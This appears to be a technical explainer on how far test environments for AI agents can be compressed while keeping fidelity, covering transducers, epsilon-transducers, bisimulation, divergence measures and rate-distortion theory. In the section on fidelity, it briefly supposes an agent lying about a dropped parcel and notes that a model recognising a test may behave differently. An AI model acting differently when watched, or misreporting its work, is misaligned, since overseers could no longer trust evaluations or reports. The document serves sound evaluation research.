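# Trade-offs between compression and fidelity in environments built to test AI agents

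## Why test environments are simplified, and what has to be measured

An AI agent is a program that takes actions, receives the results and uses them to choose its next action. Examples include robot controllers, driving systems and language models that operate a web browser. Before using an agent, developers usually try it in a test environment. This is a simulated or simplified world that stands in for deployment, the real setting where the agent will act. Every test environment leaves something out, which is a form of compression. This reduces fidelity somewhat, where fidelity is the degree to which test results still hold in deployment.

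Testing in deployment is often impractical. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites high costs, safety risks, data privacy and the inability to rerun a failed trial under the same conditions. Delays alone can also rule it out. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) notes that a single action in machine-learning engineering may be training a model, which can take days, and that checking a scientific result can take months. Quick actions can still do damage, as when a browser agent with a live user account moves money. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), by laboratories in Shanghai, Zhejiang and Singapore, adds that trials have to queue because testers own few physical robots and cannot easily copy online services in batches.

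A perfect copy of the real setting would remove the danger of testing there, but it could require far too much computing power. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) gives the example of a simple robot. A designer could in principle simulate the quantum dynamics of the whole planet around it, but no computer could run that simulation, and most questions about the robot do not need it. Testers can choose from a wide range of designs between that simulation and an empty room, but they have few settled methods for choosing. Li and colleagues found several established frameworks for checking that an environment is correct, but judged that how to evaluate its fidelity was under-researched.

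### Agents, interfaces and world models

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives an outcome yₜ, which may combine an observation with a reward. The outcome seldom reveals the whole state of the world, which is called partial observation. For example, a browser agent sees the page on its screen but not the database behind it. The agent therefore has to act on its history, the record of all past actions and outcomes. Its policy is the rule that turns a history into a probability for each possible next action.

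Since the history is all the agent has, its world matters to it only through the probabilities of outcomes given actions. The full collection of these probabilities is the interface:

p(y₀, …, yₜ | a₀, …, aₜ), for every t = 0, 1, 2, …

Outcomes may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. If a test environment and deployment have the same interface, any agent, however clever, behaves the same way in both, meaning that every history has the same probability.

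As a table, an interface is hopelessly large. With two actions and two outcomes, ten steps already give 2²⁰ combinations, over a million. A world model does the same work with a mechanism. It has hidden states that carry whatever the past contributes to the next outcome. The most convenient kind is a transducer, a machine that takes an action, emits an outcome and updates its state with fixed probabilities. Write κ(y, s′ | a, s) for the probability that the machine, in state s and given action a, emits y and moves to s′. The interface is then

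p(y₀, …, yₜ | a₀, …, aₜ) = Σ p(s₀) · κ(y₀, s₁ | a₀, s₀) · κ(y₁, s₂ | a₁, s₁) ⋯ κ(yₜ, sₜ₊₁ | aₜ, sₜ),

where the sum runs over all sequences of hidden states. Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, proved that every interface in which later actions leave earlier outcomes alone has a transducer of this form, so the convenience costs nothing in generality. (In reinforcement learning, "world model" usually means a predictor that the agent itself uses for planning. Here the model belongs to the tester.)

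Different world models can fit the same interface. Suppose a robot has a shuffled deck of 52 cards. It can turn over the top card and set it aside, or gather all the cards and reshuffle, and its camera registers only whether a card is red or black. One world model records the order of the deck, which has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possibilities. Another records only the number of red cards, r, and black cards, b, turned over since the last shuffle. The next card is red with probability (26 − r)/(52 − r − b), regardless of the order of the cards already turned over. The second model has only 27 × 27 = 729 states, but the robot could not distinguish it from the first by any experiment available to it.

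### Three ways to make an environment smaller

Replacing deck order with card counts merges hidden states but doesn't change the actions the robot can take or the outcomes it observes. A tester can also coarsen the outcomes or the actions. If the deployed robot reads all four suits, a test environment that reports only colours gives it a different interface, even if the colours have exactly the right probabilities. That environment can't reveal how skilfully or recklessly an agent bets on hearts. Rosas and colleagues define a general map between transducers with separate parts for states, outcomes and actions. They call it a "reduction" only when the parts for outcomes and actions change nothing.

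The remaining option is to cover fewer scenarios. Yang splits a world model into dynamics, rewards and a distribution of tasks, and a tester can include fewer tasks while keeping the dynamics in full detail. A driving simulator with perfect physics but no night scenes is compressed in this way.

Covering fewer scenarios can reduce the number of states needed for prediction from infinitely many to a finite number. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment with one hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, and the other holds it fixed. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the bit that is wrong with some fixed probability below one half. To predict the next reading, an observer needs to know the number of 1-readings minus the number of 0-readings since the last reset.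 An agent may hold the bit indefinitely, so this difference has no limit and the observer needs infinitely many states. If a controller always resets the bit after one or two holds, at most three readings follow each reset, and the difference can take only the seven values from −3 to 3.

The epsilon-transducer, the smallest world model whose state an observer can work out from past actions and outcomes alone, shrinks from infinite to finite, although the hidden bit has two values throughout. The saving depends entirely on the controller. If an agent holds a third time, it leaves the part of the environment that the small model describes, and someone testing a new agent rarely knows in advance what it will try.

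### What a simplification saves

At least three measures of size are in use. The simplest is memory, the number of states the world model distinguishes. The deck of cards went from 8 × 10⁶⁷ states to 729.

Information takes account of how often each state occurs. Its basic quantity is entropy, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, made the foundation of the field. For a variable Y that takes the value y with probability p(y),

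H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

Entropy is roughly the average number of bits needed to record Y. A server that is equally likely to be up or down has an entropy of 1 bit. If it is down only 10% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because guessing that it is up is usually right. Entropy reaches its maximum, log₂ m bits, when all m possible values are equally likely, so Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, interprets it as a measure of how close a distribution is to uniform.

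A world model's memory, measured by its number of states, can differ greatly from its information, measured by its entropy. Suppose a model has 1,000 states, spends 99% of its time in one of them, and divides the rest evenly among the other 999. Numbering the states takes ten bits, but the entropy is only 0.18 bits. A designer who wants fewer states may be tempted to merge the 999 rare ones, although this lowers the entropy by only about 0.1 bits. Those rare states may well be the ones of interest for safety testing. Rosas and colleagues note that the model with the fewest states is not necessarily the one with the lowest entropy, although the two are the same among predictive models, whose states contain only information from the past.

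Entropy alone does not show how much a simplified environment retains of the original, since a simulator can add randomness of its own. Mutual information fills the gap. *Information Complexity and the Quest for Interactive Compression (A Survey)* (2015) gives the definition

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z),

the drop in uncertainty about X for someone who learns Z. Let X be the real server, up or down with equal probability, and let Z be a flag in the test environment. A flag that always matches the server carries 1 bit about it. A flag that matches 90% of the time, whichever state the server is in, carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A flag set by an independent coin toss has a full bit of entropy and carries nothing.

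Splitting an environment's model into modules can save computing time without removing detail. Boyd and colleagues study world models split this way, with a separate state for each module, and one of their examples is an agent on a grid. A single transducer for a grid of 100 by 100 cells has 10,000 states, and its transition table has 100 million entries for each action. If one module tracks the horizontal position and another the vertical, each has only 100 states and a table of 10,000 entries per action. Together they can still represent all 10,000 positions, so the split removes nothing from the interface or from the information about the agent's position. The modules can also run in parallel, and each needs only the part of the history relevant to it. A tester with limited computing time may gain more from a split like this than from removing detail.

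### How far apart two environments are

The other side of the trade-off is the loss of fidelity, which the tester has to measure by comparing two probability distributions. For example, a server might be down 10% of the time in deployment (distribution P) and 1% of the time in the test environment (distribution Q).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the test from deployment is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ (P(y) / Q(y)),

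which comes to 0.21 bits. Chodrow explains it as surprise. Someone who believes Q and watches a world that follows P will see frequencies that Q makes improbable, and the improbability grows exponentially with the number of observations, at a rate the divergence sets. In 100 independent checks of the server, a believer in the 1% figure should expect to see ten failures less than once in a million runs. A discrepancy that looks slight at one step can thus become glaring over a long test.

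The divergence is not symmetric, and exchanging P and Q gives 0.10 bits. It is infinite exactly when the test environment omits something that deployment contains. For example, if the simulated server never goes down, Q assigns probability zero to an event that has probability 10% under P, so D(P ‖ Q) is infinite. *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) explains that mutual information is also a divergence of this kind, between the joint distribution of two variables and the one they would have if they were independent.

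Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It always lies between 0 and 1, and for two outcomes it is the gap between the two probabilities of either outcome, 0.09 in the running example. If the simulated server never fails, the distance rises only to 0.10, while the divergence jumps from 0.21 bits to infinity. Total variation suits a tester who wants to know how far any estimated probability could be off. Divergence penalises the omission of a possible outcome, which may be the one the test was meant to examine. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation is at most the square root of half the divergence, with the divergence in natural units (bits multiplied by 0.693). The bound is loose in the running example, at 0.27 against a true value of 0.09.

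### Fidelity depends on the question

None of these numbers can be used to determine which differences matter, because that depends on the behaviour being tested. A simulated warehouse with accurate floors, shelves and friction may predict a delivery robot's collision rate very well. It can't be used to find out whether the robot's language model would lie about a parcel it had dropped, because nobody in the warehouse receives reports, there is no record the agent could falsify, and it would gain nothing by lying. An office simulated entirely in text, with a manager, a log and a missed deadline, could be used to test for lying even though it has no physics. The office would have to seem real to the model, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

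In terms of the measures above, each question is about the probability of an event, such as a collision or a false report. If the total variation distance between two environments were zero for every sequence of actions, every question about the agent's conduct would have the same answer in both. Otherwise, one event can have similar probabilities in the two environments while another has very different ones.

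An interface can be perfect from the agent's side and still omit facts that a tester needs. The 729-state card model does not record whether the robot has just discarded the ace of spades, because the robot could never have seen the difference. Similarly, if an agent's action wipes a stranger's files and no later outcome depends on it, a reduction that preserves the interface may merge the worlds with and without the files. The agent acts identically in both, but a tester who wants to count the harm has to keep a variable that records whether the files survive.

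### From perfect to almost perfect

*AI in a vat* (April 2025) formalized the trade-off between compression and fidelity. The title refers to the philosophers' brain in a vat, which is fed artificial signals and may have no way to discover that it lacks a body. Rosas and colleagues asked how small a world model can become without giving the agent inside a way to discover that its world is artificial. They assumed nothing about the agent's policy, architecture or abilities. Earlier work on world models had mostly aimed to improve agents' performance, whereas this paper aimed to help the people testing them.

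They hold throughout to what they call "the dictum of perfect reconstruction", which requires the small model to reproduce every probability in the interface exactly. Real test environments do not come near this standard, and they accept that it is of limited practical use to testers. Their conclusion suggests ways to loosen it, including rate-distortion theory, which relates the amount of detail kept to the error allowed, and approximate forms of the rules for merging states. They leave open what "almost perfect" should mean, but mention candidates ranging from small average errors to min-max regret bounds. Regret is the shortfall from relying on the simplified world instead of the full one, and a min-max design minimizes the largest possible shortfall.

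Measuring fidelity by average error or by worst-case error can give very different results. Suppose a test environment matches deployment exactly on 999 of 1,000 equally likely action sequences and has a total variation distance of 1 from deployment on the last. Its average error is 0.001, but its worst-case error is 1. An agent that settles on the last sequence will face outcomes in deployment that never occurred in the test.

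## Simplification without loss

A tester can remove whatever does not affect accuracy before deciding how much error to accept. How much can be removed this way depends heavily on the interface. Rosas and colleagues start from the largest possible world model, whose state is the entire history of actions and outcomes. The model produces each outcome with the probability the interface assigns it given that history, then adds the new action and outcome to its record. They compare it to Funes, the Borges character who cannot forget anything. The model's memory grows without limit, but such a model exists for every interface, so there is always one to start simplifying from.

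### Merging states that behave identically

A reduction changes only a transducer's states, and it preserves the interface if it joins only states that behave identically. A grouping of states with this property is a bisimulation. Two states s and s′ may share a group only if, for every action a,

1. every outcome y has the same probability from both: p(y | s, a) = p(y | s′, a);
2. after each outcome y that can occur, both have the same probability of moving into each group C: p(C | s, a, y) = p(C | s′, a, y).

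Grouping two states together preserves the probabilities of the next observation if both states have the same outcome probabilities. It also preserves the probabilities of all later observations if both states have the same probability of moving to each group, because the states within each group also behave alike.

The formal definition in Rosas and colleagues' paper leaves y out of the transition condition and compares only the overall probabilities of moving into C. Their proof uses the stricter version above, and the difference matters. Suppose a robot presses a button beside a door. A lamp turns green or red with equal probability, and the door unlocks half the time. In one state of the simulator, green means the door has unlocked, while in another the wiring is reversed and green means it has stayed locked. The lamp's probabilities are the same in both states, and so are the door's,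 but a simulator that merged them would have no correct rule for connecting the lamp to the door.

A program can find the coarsest bisimulation by starting with groups of states that have the same outcome probabilities. It then splits any group whose members differ in where they lead, and repeats this until no more groups split. With n states, that takes at most n rounds.

### Merging histories with the same future

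A tester can also ignore the hidden states and merge histories directly. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent if they give the same probabilities to everything that could follow, whatever the agent does:

p(future outcomes | h, future actions) = p(future outcomes | h′, future actions).

Each class of equivalent histories becomes one state of a new transducer. Suppose h and h′ are equivalent, and the agent takes action a and receives outcome y after each. The probability of any later sequence is then the probability of y followed by that sequence, divided by the probability of y. Both of these probabilities are the same for h and h′, so the longer histories are also equivalent. The next state therefore depends only on the current state, the action and the outcome.

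Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield introduced this machine, the epsilon-transducer, in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014). Computational mechanics studies how much memory a random process needs and how that memory is organised. Their paper extended the field from processes that run by themselves to processes that respond to inputs.

The epsilon-transducer is the unique smallest predictive model, meaning the smallest model whose states contain only information from the past. Suppose histories h and h′ can both lead to state r in some other predictive model. Because r contains only information from the past, it adds nothing to h, so the future given h and r is the same as the future given h alone. Because r is a state of a world model, it also contains everything from the past that matters to the future, so the future given h and r is the same as the future given r alone.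 The future given h is therefore the same as the future given r. The same is true of h′, so the two histories have the same future and belong to the same class.

Each state of the rival model thus fits inside a single class, so the rival has at least as many states as the epsilon-transducer. Merging the rival's states that belong to the same class gives the epsilon-transducer, apart from the names of the states. Barnett and Crutchfield had proved that the epsilon-transducer is minimal compared with other ways of partitioning histories. Rosas and colleagues extended the result to all predictive models and showed that bisimulation always reduces such a model to the minimum.

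Bayesian beliefs are one common predictive model. An observer who knows how the hidden machine works, but not which state it is in, can keep a probability b(s) for each state and update it after every step:

b′(s′) = (1/Z) Σ κ(y, s′ | a, s) b(s),

where the sum runs over the old states s and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. These beliefs are themselves the states of a transducer with the same interface. Merging beliefs that make the same predictions produces the epsilon-transducer, whichever hidden machine the observer started from.

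This limits what any agent could learn through the interface. If an agent acts on a fact about its environment that the epsilon-transducer's state doesn't capture, it must have learned that fact in training or through a channel the tester overlooked.

### The card deck, worked through

The card-drawing robot that sees only colours shows how far each kind of merging can go. Suppose its camera also reports "no card" when the robot shuffles or tries to draw from an empty deck. The model that stores the order of the cards needs 226 bits to distinguish the 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders of a full deck.

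Bisimulation merges all orders in this model with the same sequence of colours. A full deck has 52!/(26! · 26!) ≈ 5 × 10¹⁴ such sequences, and partly used decks bring the total to about 2 × 10¹⁵. No further merging is possible, because any two of these sequences produce different outcomes at some draw.

Merging histories shrinks the model much more. After a fair shuffle, all colour arrangements of the remaining cards are equally likely, so only the counts of red and black cards already seen matter. This gives the model 27 × 27 = 729 states, which take 10 bits to number. No two of these states can be merged, because different counts always lead to different futures. After r red and b black cards, a robot that kept drawing until it saw "no card" would find exactly 26 − r more red cards and 26 − b more black ones.

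The two methods give such different results because the order of the deck fixes future colours in advance, while the counts contain only information from the past. No observer could have the deck's information about the future, and merging states cannot remove it.

In the version that Rosas and colleagues describe, the robot moves the top card to the back of the deck instead of discarding it. They track the same counts of red and black, but these are no longer enough, because in a deck of 52 the 53rd draw after a shuffle shows the same card as the first. The robot can therefore use the order of the colours it has seen to predict later draws. The smallest predictive model must store that order, so it has about 10¹⁵ states, more than a trillion times as many as when cards are discarded.

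A predictive model can also be larger than the hidden machine it replaces. Baltieri and colleagues give an example of a hidden bit that needs infinitely many predictive states, and Rosas and colleagues note that the predictive states of a finite machine can even form fractal patterns in the space of beliefs. A tester looking for a small exact model therefore has to consider both predictive models and hidden machines.

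### Where merging stops short

Even without information about the future, a model can contain redundancy that merging duplicate states doesn't remove. Suppose that state C behaves from then on like state A or like state B, with equal probability. C duplicates neither, so bisimulation keeps all three states. But C can be removed by replacing each transition into it with transitions to A and B, each with half the original probability.

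One can detect such cases by listing, for each state, the probability of every outcome sequence under every action sequence. Bisimulation can only merge states whose lists are identical. The canonical dimension of a transducer is the largest number of its lists that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. C's list is the average of A's and B's, so it does not increase the dimension. For a transducer with n states, sequences of up to n steps are enough to find the canonical dimension.

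Rosas and colleagues report a theorem that if the canonical dimension equals the number of states, no transducer with fewer states can generate the same interface. This is true if the smaller machine must reproduce what the original does from every starting distribution. It can fail for a single starting distribution. In the deck of cards, for example, all 2 × 10¹⁵ colour sequences have independent lists, but 729 states are enough when the deck starts out shuffled.

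When the canonical dimension is lower than the number of states, a smaller ordinary transducer may or may not exist. Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm that finds the smallest one. Even for hidden Markov models, which are transducers without actions, researchers have only partly solved the problem. Loosening the merging rule, as bisimulation metrics do, would not help here because it distorts the interface.

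### Negative "probabilities"

Suppose a device holds two bits. A robot can write any of the four pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, or read either the left or the right bit, but reading one resets both to 0. The device's epsilon-transducer has four states, one for each pair, and no ordinary transducer can model the device with fewer. But the four lists of probabilities are linearly dependent, because the robot can never read both bits of a stored pair. The list for 11 equals the list for 10 plus the list for 01 minus the list for 00.

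The device therefore needs only three states if the model may use negative weights. When the robot writes 11, the model gives weight 1 to state 10, weight 1 to state 01 and weight −1 to state 00. The weights add up to 1, as probabilities would. If the robot then reads the left bit, the weight on a reading of 1 is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the weight on a reading of 0 is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The right bit works the same way. Every probability the robot could check is correct, although one hidden weight is negative.

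Rosas and colleagues call a model of this kind a generalised transducer. It computes the interface by multiplying matrices:

p(y₀, …, yₜ | a₀, …, aₜ) = uᵀ · A(yₜ | aₜ) ⋯ A(y₀ | a₀) · v.

In an ordinary transducer, v is the starting distribution, the matrices A contain transition probabilities, and u is a row of ones that adds up the result. A generalised transducer may have negative entries, as long as the final products are the right probabilities. Standard linear algebra can then remove the dependent states. The tester arranges the lists in a matrix, uses a singular value decomposition to find its independent directions, and rewrites the model in terms of them.

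With negative weights allowed, the minimum number of states is the number of linearly independent futures that different histories can lead to. For the deck of cards, this is still 729 because different counts lead to final tallies that never overlap, so 729 is the minimum for any kind of transducer.

However, the hidden states lose their meaning, because a simulator cannot pick state 00 with probability −1. It can still generate outcomes by carrying the full set of weights forward and computing the probability of each possible observation, but a tester who wants to know whether a file still existed at step 40 has no state to look up. The saving can also be smaller than it seems, because an ordinary simulator of the two-bit device stores one of four labels, which takes two bits, whereas the generalised one stores three numbers.

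Rosas and colleagues conclude from these results that efficiency and interpretability trade off against each other, and that no single world model is best for every purpose. They recommend generalised transducers for running tests with as few states as possible, and the epsilon-transducer for studying what an agent can learn. They propose using models that run backwards to find out why a test went wrong.

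### Tracing a bad outcome backwards

A transducer is reversible if it has a second set of probabilities that takes it from each state to the previous one and still generates the same interface. A tester could start such a model in an undesirable final state and run it backward to find where things began to go wrong.

Bayes' rule gives the only candidate for the backward probabilities:

κᴿ(y, s | a, s′) = κ(y, s′ | a, s) · p(s | a) / p(s′ | a).

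Rosas and colleagues proved that this works if and only if p(s | s′, all actions) = p(s | s′, a), where a is the action taken between s and s′. In other words, given the later state and that one action, the agent's other actions must provide no further information about the earlier state. Transducers without actions always meet this condition, as do those in which the later state and the action determine the earlier state. An example of the second kind is a deck of cards where the robot can only move the top card to the back or the back card to the top.

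The 729-state card model fails the condition because a shuffle resets both counts to zero, and the number of cards the robot had drawn before the shuffle depends on earlier actions. A channel that repeats the agent's previous action as its next outcome also fails, because in reverse each outcome would come before the action that caused it.

These restrictions matter less once a test is over, because the tester then has a log of every action. Rosas and colleagues show that any transducer can run backwards if each step may use the whole log. They also define retrodictive beliefs, which are the probabilities of the starting states given everything that happened later. For example, suppose a simulated office has its backups switched off in 10% of runs. An agent loses data in half of those runs, but in only 1% of the others. Of the runs that end in data loss, 0.05/(0.05 + 0.009), or about 85%,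 began with the backups off.

Reconstructing an accident requires a model that still contains the cause. The epsilon-transducer is a poor choice for this because it drops past events as soon as they stop affecting future outcomes.

### Splitting a model into modules

An agent's position on a grid splits easily into horizontal and vertical modules, but it is less obvious how to divide most environments. In December 2025, Boyd and colleagues published two tests for finding the divisions.

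"Intransducibility" is a measure that applies when the tester can see the hidden variables. It tests whether a set of hidden variables R could serve as the memory of a module that turns inputs X into outputs Y. It sums over time the mutual information between the past and the module's future, given the present value of R and all future inputs. The total is zero exactly when R carries everything from the past that the module needs. An algorithm then looks for the smallest set of variables that passes the test, splits it off as a module, and repeats the search on the remainder.

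A solar-powered Mars rover illustrates this. Its model has four hidden variables: position, weather, battery charge and internal temperature. The algorithm first splits off navigation, because the camera image depends on the motor commands only through the rover's position. Battery charge and internal temperature form one module that it can't split, because temperature affects the battery's efficiency and the heater needs power. The weather, which no command can influence, forms another module.

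A tester who cannot observe the hidden variables can use "acausality", which needs only inputs and outputs. It measures how much past outputs help predict future inputs once past inputs are known. If acausality is zero, some transducer could produce the outputs from the inputs.

Boyd and colleagues also proved that joining epsilon-transducers in a chain gives the epsilon-transducer of the whole, so a tester could minimise each module separately. This works only if the upstream module can produce every signal that distinguishes the downstream module's states. If a signal never arrives, states that differ only in their response to it can merge.

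A tester can then leave out modules that a test does not need. For a daytime drive to a waypoint, Boyd and colleagues keep only the navigation module because they assume the sun easily recharges the battery. At night, when the rover stands still, they keep the weather module and the power-and-temperature module. The probabilities of the remaining outcomes stay exact, but the agent no longer observes the omitted ones. A daytime test built this way could not reveal whether an agent drives recklessly enough to drain the battery.

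The method is so far only theoretical. Boyd and colleagues present no empirical cases, and they note that both measures require probabilities over long histories, which may be intractable to compute. The method also excludes feedback, whereas an agent's actions normally depend on earlier outcomes. In a log of ordinary behaviour, past outcomes would help predict future actions, so acausality would be above zero even for a normal environment. A tester would therefore need to collect data with actions fixed in advance or chosen at random.

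### Why exact equality is rare

All these methods remove only perfect redundancy, and small irregularities are enough to destroy it. The 729-state card model depends on a perfectly fair shuffle. If a real shuffle tends to leave neighbouring cards together, some of the old order remains, and two histories with the same counts no longer have exactly the same future.

The simplified model must also be exact for every action available to the agent, including actions it never takes. Baltieri and colleagues drop this requirement for the hidden bit by considering only a controller that never holds it more than twice in a row. Their model has five states for normal operation and a sixth, a "sink", which it enters if anything attempts an unsupported action. From then on it emits only a failure symbol. The tester can see that the agent has left the region where the model is valid, but cannot continue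 the test.

Testers often have to estimate a model's probabilities from data. Suppose two states are duplicates, each with a 10% chance of an error message, and the tester has observed each of them 1,000 times. The two estimates will typically differ by about one percentage point and will match exactly only about 3% of the time. A program that merged only states with equal estimates would miss nearly all the duplicates.

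If states can merge when their probabilities are close rather than equal, the groups are no longer clearly defined. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a state with a 10% error rate could merge with one at 11%, and the one at 11% with one at 12%, but the states at 10% and 12% are too far apart to merge with each other.

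## Rate-distortion theory applied to an environment

Setting a tolerance for each pair of states does not produce clear groups. Rate-distortion theory avoids this problem by setting a single limit on the average error of the whole simplification and finding the least information needed to meet it. Claude Shannon outlined the idea in 1948 and proved the central theorem in 1959. Engineers mostly apply the theory to sound, images and other data, but it works for anything with a known probability distribution, including the state of an environment.

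### The rate-distortion function

The source is whatever the tester wants to compress, a random quantity X with probabilities p(x). For example, X could be the state of a file server that is busy in half of all episodes and quiet in the other half, where an episode is one run of a task. The tester has records of real episodes and wants to build a test episode from each while storing as little as possible. An encoder turns a block of n real episodes into one of M stored descriptions, and a decoder turns that description into n settings for the test environment, each written Z. Together they form a code whose rate is log₂(M)/n bits per episode.

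The distortion measure d(x, z) is a number for how bad it is to show the agent z when the truth was x. The simplest choice, Hamming distortion, is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ, so its average is the fraction of episodes in which the test environment has the wrong setting. The rate-distortion function is

R(D) = min I(X; Z), over all p(z | x) with average distortion at most D.

Mutual information is the right quantity to minimise because the test episodes can contain information about the real ones only if the stored description carried it.

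By Shannon's theorem, codes that work on long enough blocks can bring average distortion as close to D as the tester likes at any rate above R(D), but no code can do this at a rate below R(D). Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, prove that such codes exist above R(D) by drawing the M reconstructions at random. One random reconstruction fits a given block with probability of about 2 to the power −n·I(X; Z), so a list of slightly more than 2 to the power n·I(X; Z) reconstructions almost certainly contains a fit.

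For a flag that is on with probability p, where p is at most one half, the function has a simple form. Write H(p) for the entropy of such a flag. Then

R(D) = H(p) − H(D) for D up to p, and R(D) = 0 beyond that.

Someone who knows Z is unsure about X only to the extent that they are unsure whether Z is wrong. Z is wrong with probability D, so this uncertainty is at most H(D) bits, and Z must carry at least H(p) − H(D) bits. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) shows that this bound can be achieved by making the errors independent of Z. Once D reaches p, the tester can store nothing and always use the more common setting.

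The file server's traffic level has p = 0.5, so recording it perfectly takes 1 bit per episode. If the tester accepts the wrong level in 10% of episodes, the minimum falls to 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

### Computing the curve

Most sources have no such formula. The usual approach is to replace the limit on distortion with a price λ, and minimise

I(X; Z) + λ · (average distortion).

This is the Lagrangian form of the problem. The multiplier λ is the number of bits worth storing to reduce the average distortion by one unit, and each λ corresponds to the point where the curve has slope −λ. For a single flag under Hamming distortion, λ = log₂((1 − D)/D), where D is the fraction of settings that are wrong. Removing errors takes 3.17 bits per error when 10% of the settings are wrong, and 6.63 bits per error when 1% are wrong.

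Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently found a way to solve the Lagrangian problem in 1972. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm runs as follows:

1. Choose λ, and start with equal probabilities q(z) for all the settings the test environment could have.
2. For each real state x, set p(z | x) proportional to q(z) · 2^(−λ·d(x, z)). Settings that represent x badly lose weight exponentially.
3. Recompute how often each setting occurs: q(z) = Σ p(x) p(z | x), summed over x.
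4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rate stops changing, then record the rate and the distortion as one point on the curve.
5. Choose another λ and start again.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase the Lagrangian, and Imre Csiszár later proved that the process converges to the true minimum. For a flag with p = 0.3, Krishnamachari reached machine precision in 20 to 50 rounds.

Huffmann and Boche (2025), in *Computability of the Optimizer for Rate Distortion Functions*, proved that the minimum rate R(D) is usually computable, but the probabilities p(z | x) that achieve it are in general not, even for simple distortion measures. No program can take an arbitrary source and distortion measure and return those probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy. Part of the difficulty is that several sets of probabilities may achieve the same minimum. A tester can therefore know how many bits are needed without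 knowing which details those bits should record.

### Choosing the source

To treat an environment as a source, the tester must decide what varies and with what probabilities. The most direct choice is the environment's state, with each state weighted by how often it occurs, which depends on the agent. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) surveys research that limits how much information an agent's actions may carry about the state. Some of this research fixes the distribution of states in advance. Other work uses the states that the agent's current policy visits, so the source changes whenever the policy does. The problem is harder for a tester, because weights taken from an older agent's logs may be close to zero for a state that a new agent seeks out.

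A tester can also compress histories, since Rosas and colleagues showed that the complete history always works as a world model's state. The distortion measure would then compare histories, for instance by how much their predictions differ. If distortion is zero only for histories with the same future, the rate-distortion function at D = 0 equals the entropy of the epsilon-transducer's state. The epsilon-transducer is the lossless end of the curve, and codes that merge histories with slightly different futures make up the rest. The source being compressed depends on the agent, because histories contain actions, and on the length of the test.

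The third option is to treat the whole environment as a random draw from the tester's beliefs about deployment. *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) applies this approach to an agent learning in an unknown world. The source is the agent's current belief about the true environment, and the code produces a simplified environment that the agent then plans for. The agent's beliefs change after each episode, so it has to solve the compression problem again. *Provably Efficient Information-Directed Sampling Algorithms for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to games in which the players do not know how the state will change. In both papers the simplified environment is something for agents to learn, but a tester could use the same mathematics to choose a small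 set of environments to stand in for many. The tester would need a way to measure the distance between whole models.

The amount of information to compress can differ greatly depending on whether the source is the environment's states or the tester's beliefs about which environment it is. Suppose a server has a million equally likely states and a tester knows exactly how it works. The entropy of the states is about 20 bits, but the entropy of the tester's beliefs is zero because there is only one candidate server. If the tester instead knows only that the deployed server will have one of eight equally likely configurations, the entropy of the beliefs is 3 bits, however complicated each configuration is.

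### A file server with two flags

The file server now has a second flag, the backup flag, which records whether the files have a backup. As before, the traffic flag is equally likely to be busy or quiet. The backup is missing in 1% of episodes, whatever the traffic. An agent that deletes a file does harm only if the backup is missing. The source is the pair of flags in each episode. The tester counts each wrong flag as one error, so D is the average number of wrong flags per episode.

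Storing both flags perfectly takes 1 + 0.081 = 1.081 bits. Because the flags are independent and their errors simply add up, the tester can treat them separately and look for the best way to divide the errors between them:

R(D) = min { [1 − H(D₁)] + [0.081 − H(D₂)] }, with D₁ + D₂ = D.

Here D₁ is the error rate for traffic, at most 0.5, and D₂ the error rate for the backup, at most 0.01.

The best division of bits between the two flags depends on how many bits it takes to remove an error from each. If the tester stores nothing about traffic, the traffic flag is wrong half the time, and correcting it initially takes log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0 bits per error. If the tester stores nothing about the backup, the test environment always has one, which is wrong in 1% of episodes, and correcting that flag initially takes log₂(0.99/0.01) = 6.63 bits per error. As the tester stores more about traffic, the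 number of bits per error rises, but it reaches 6.63 only when the traffic flag is also wrong in just 1% of episodes. Every bit is better used on traffic until that point, when the traffic flag has used 1 − H(0.01) = 0.919 bits.

So the optimal code uses its first 0.919 bits only for traffic and divides the remaining 0.162 bits equally between traffic and the backup flag. This gives R(D) = 1 − H(D − 0.01) for D between 0.02 and 0.51, and R(D) = 1.081 − 2H(D/2) for D below 0.02.

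| Bits kept per episode | Bits about traffic | Bits about the backup | Traffic flag wrong | Backup flag wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.714 | 0.714 | 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.919 | 0.919 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.990 | 0.955 | 0.035 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1.081 | 1 | 0.081 | 0% | 0% |

Engineers call this pattern reverse water-filling. Any number of independent flags share a common error level ν, and the best error rate for flag j is the smaller of ν and pⱼ, the probability that the flag is on. A flag with pⱼ below ν gets no bits. *Stochastic Chase Decoding for BMS Channels via Rate Distortion Theory* (Berman, Doubchak and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to error correction, where a decoder tries flipping bits that may have been corrupted. The decoder should never flip a bit whose chance of being wrong is below the common level.

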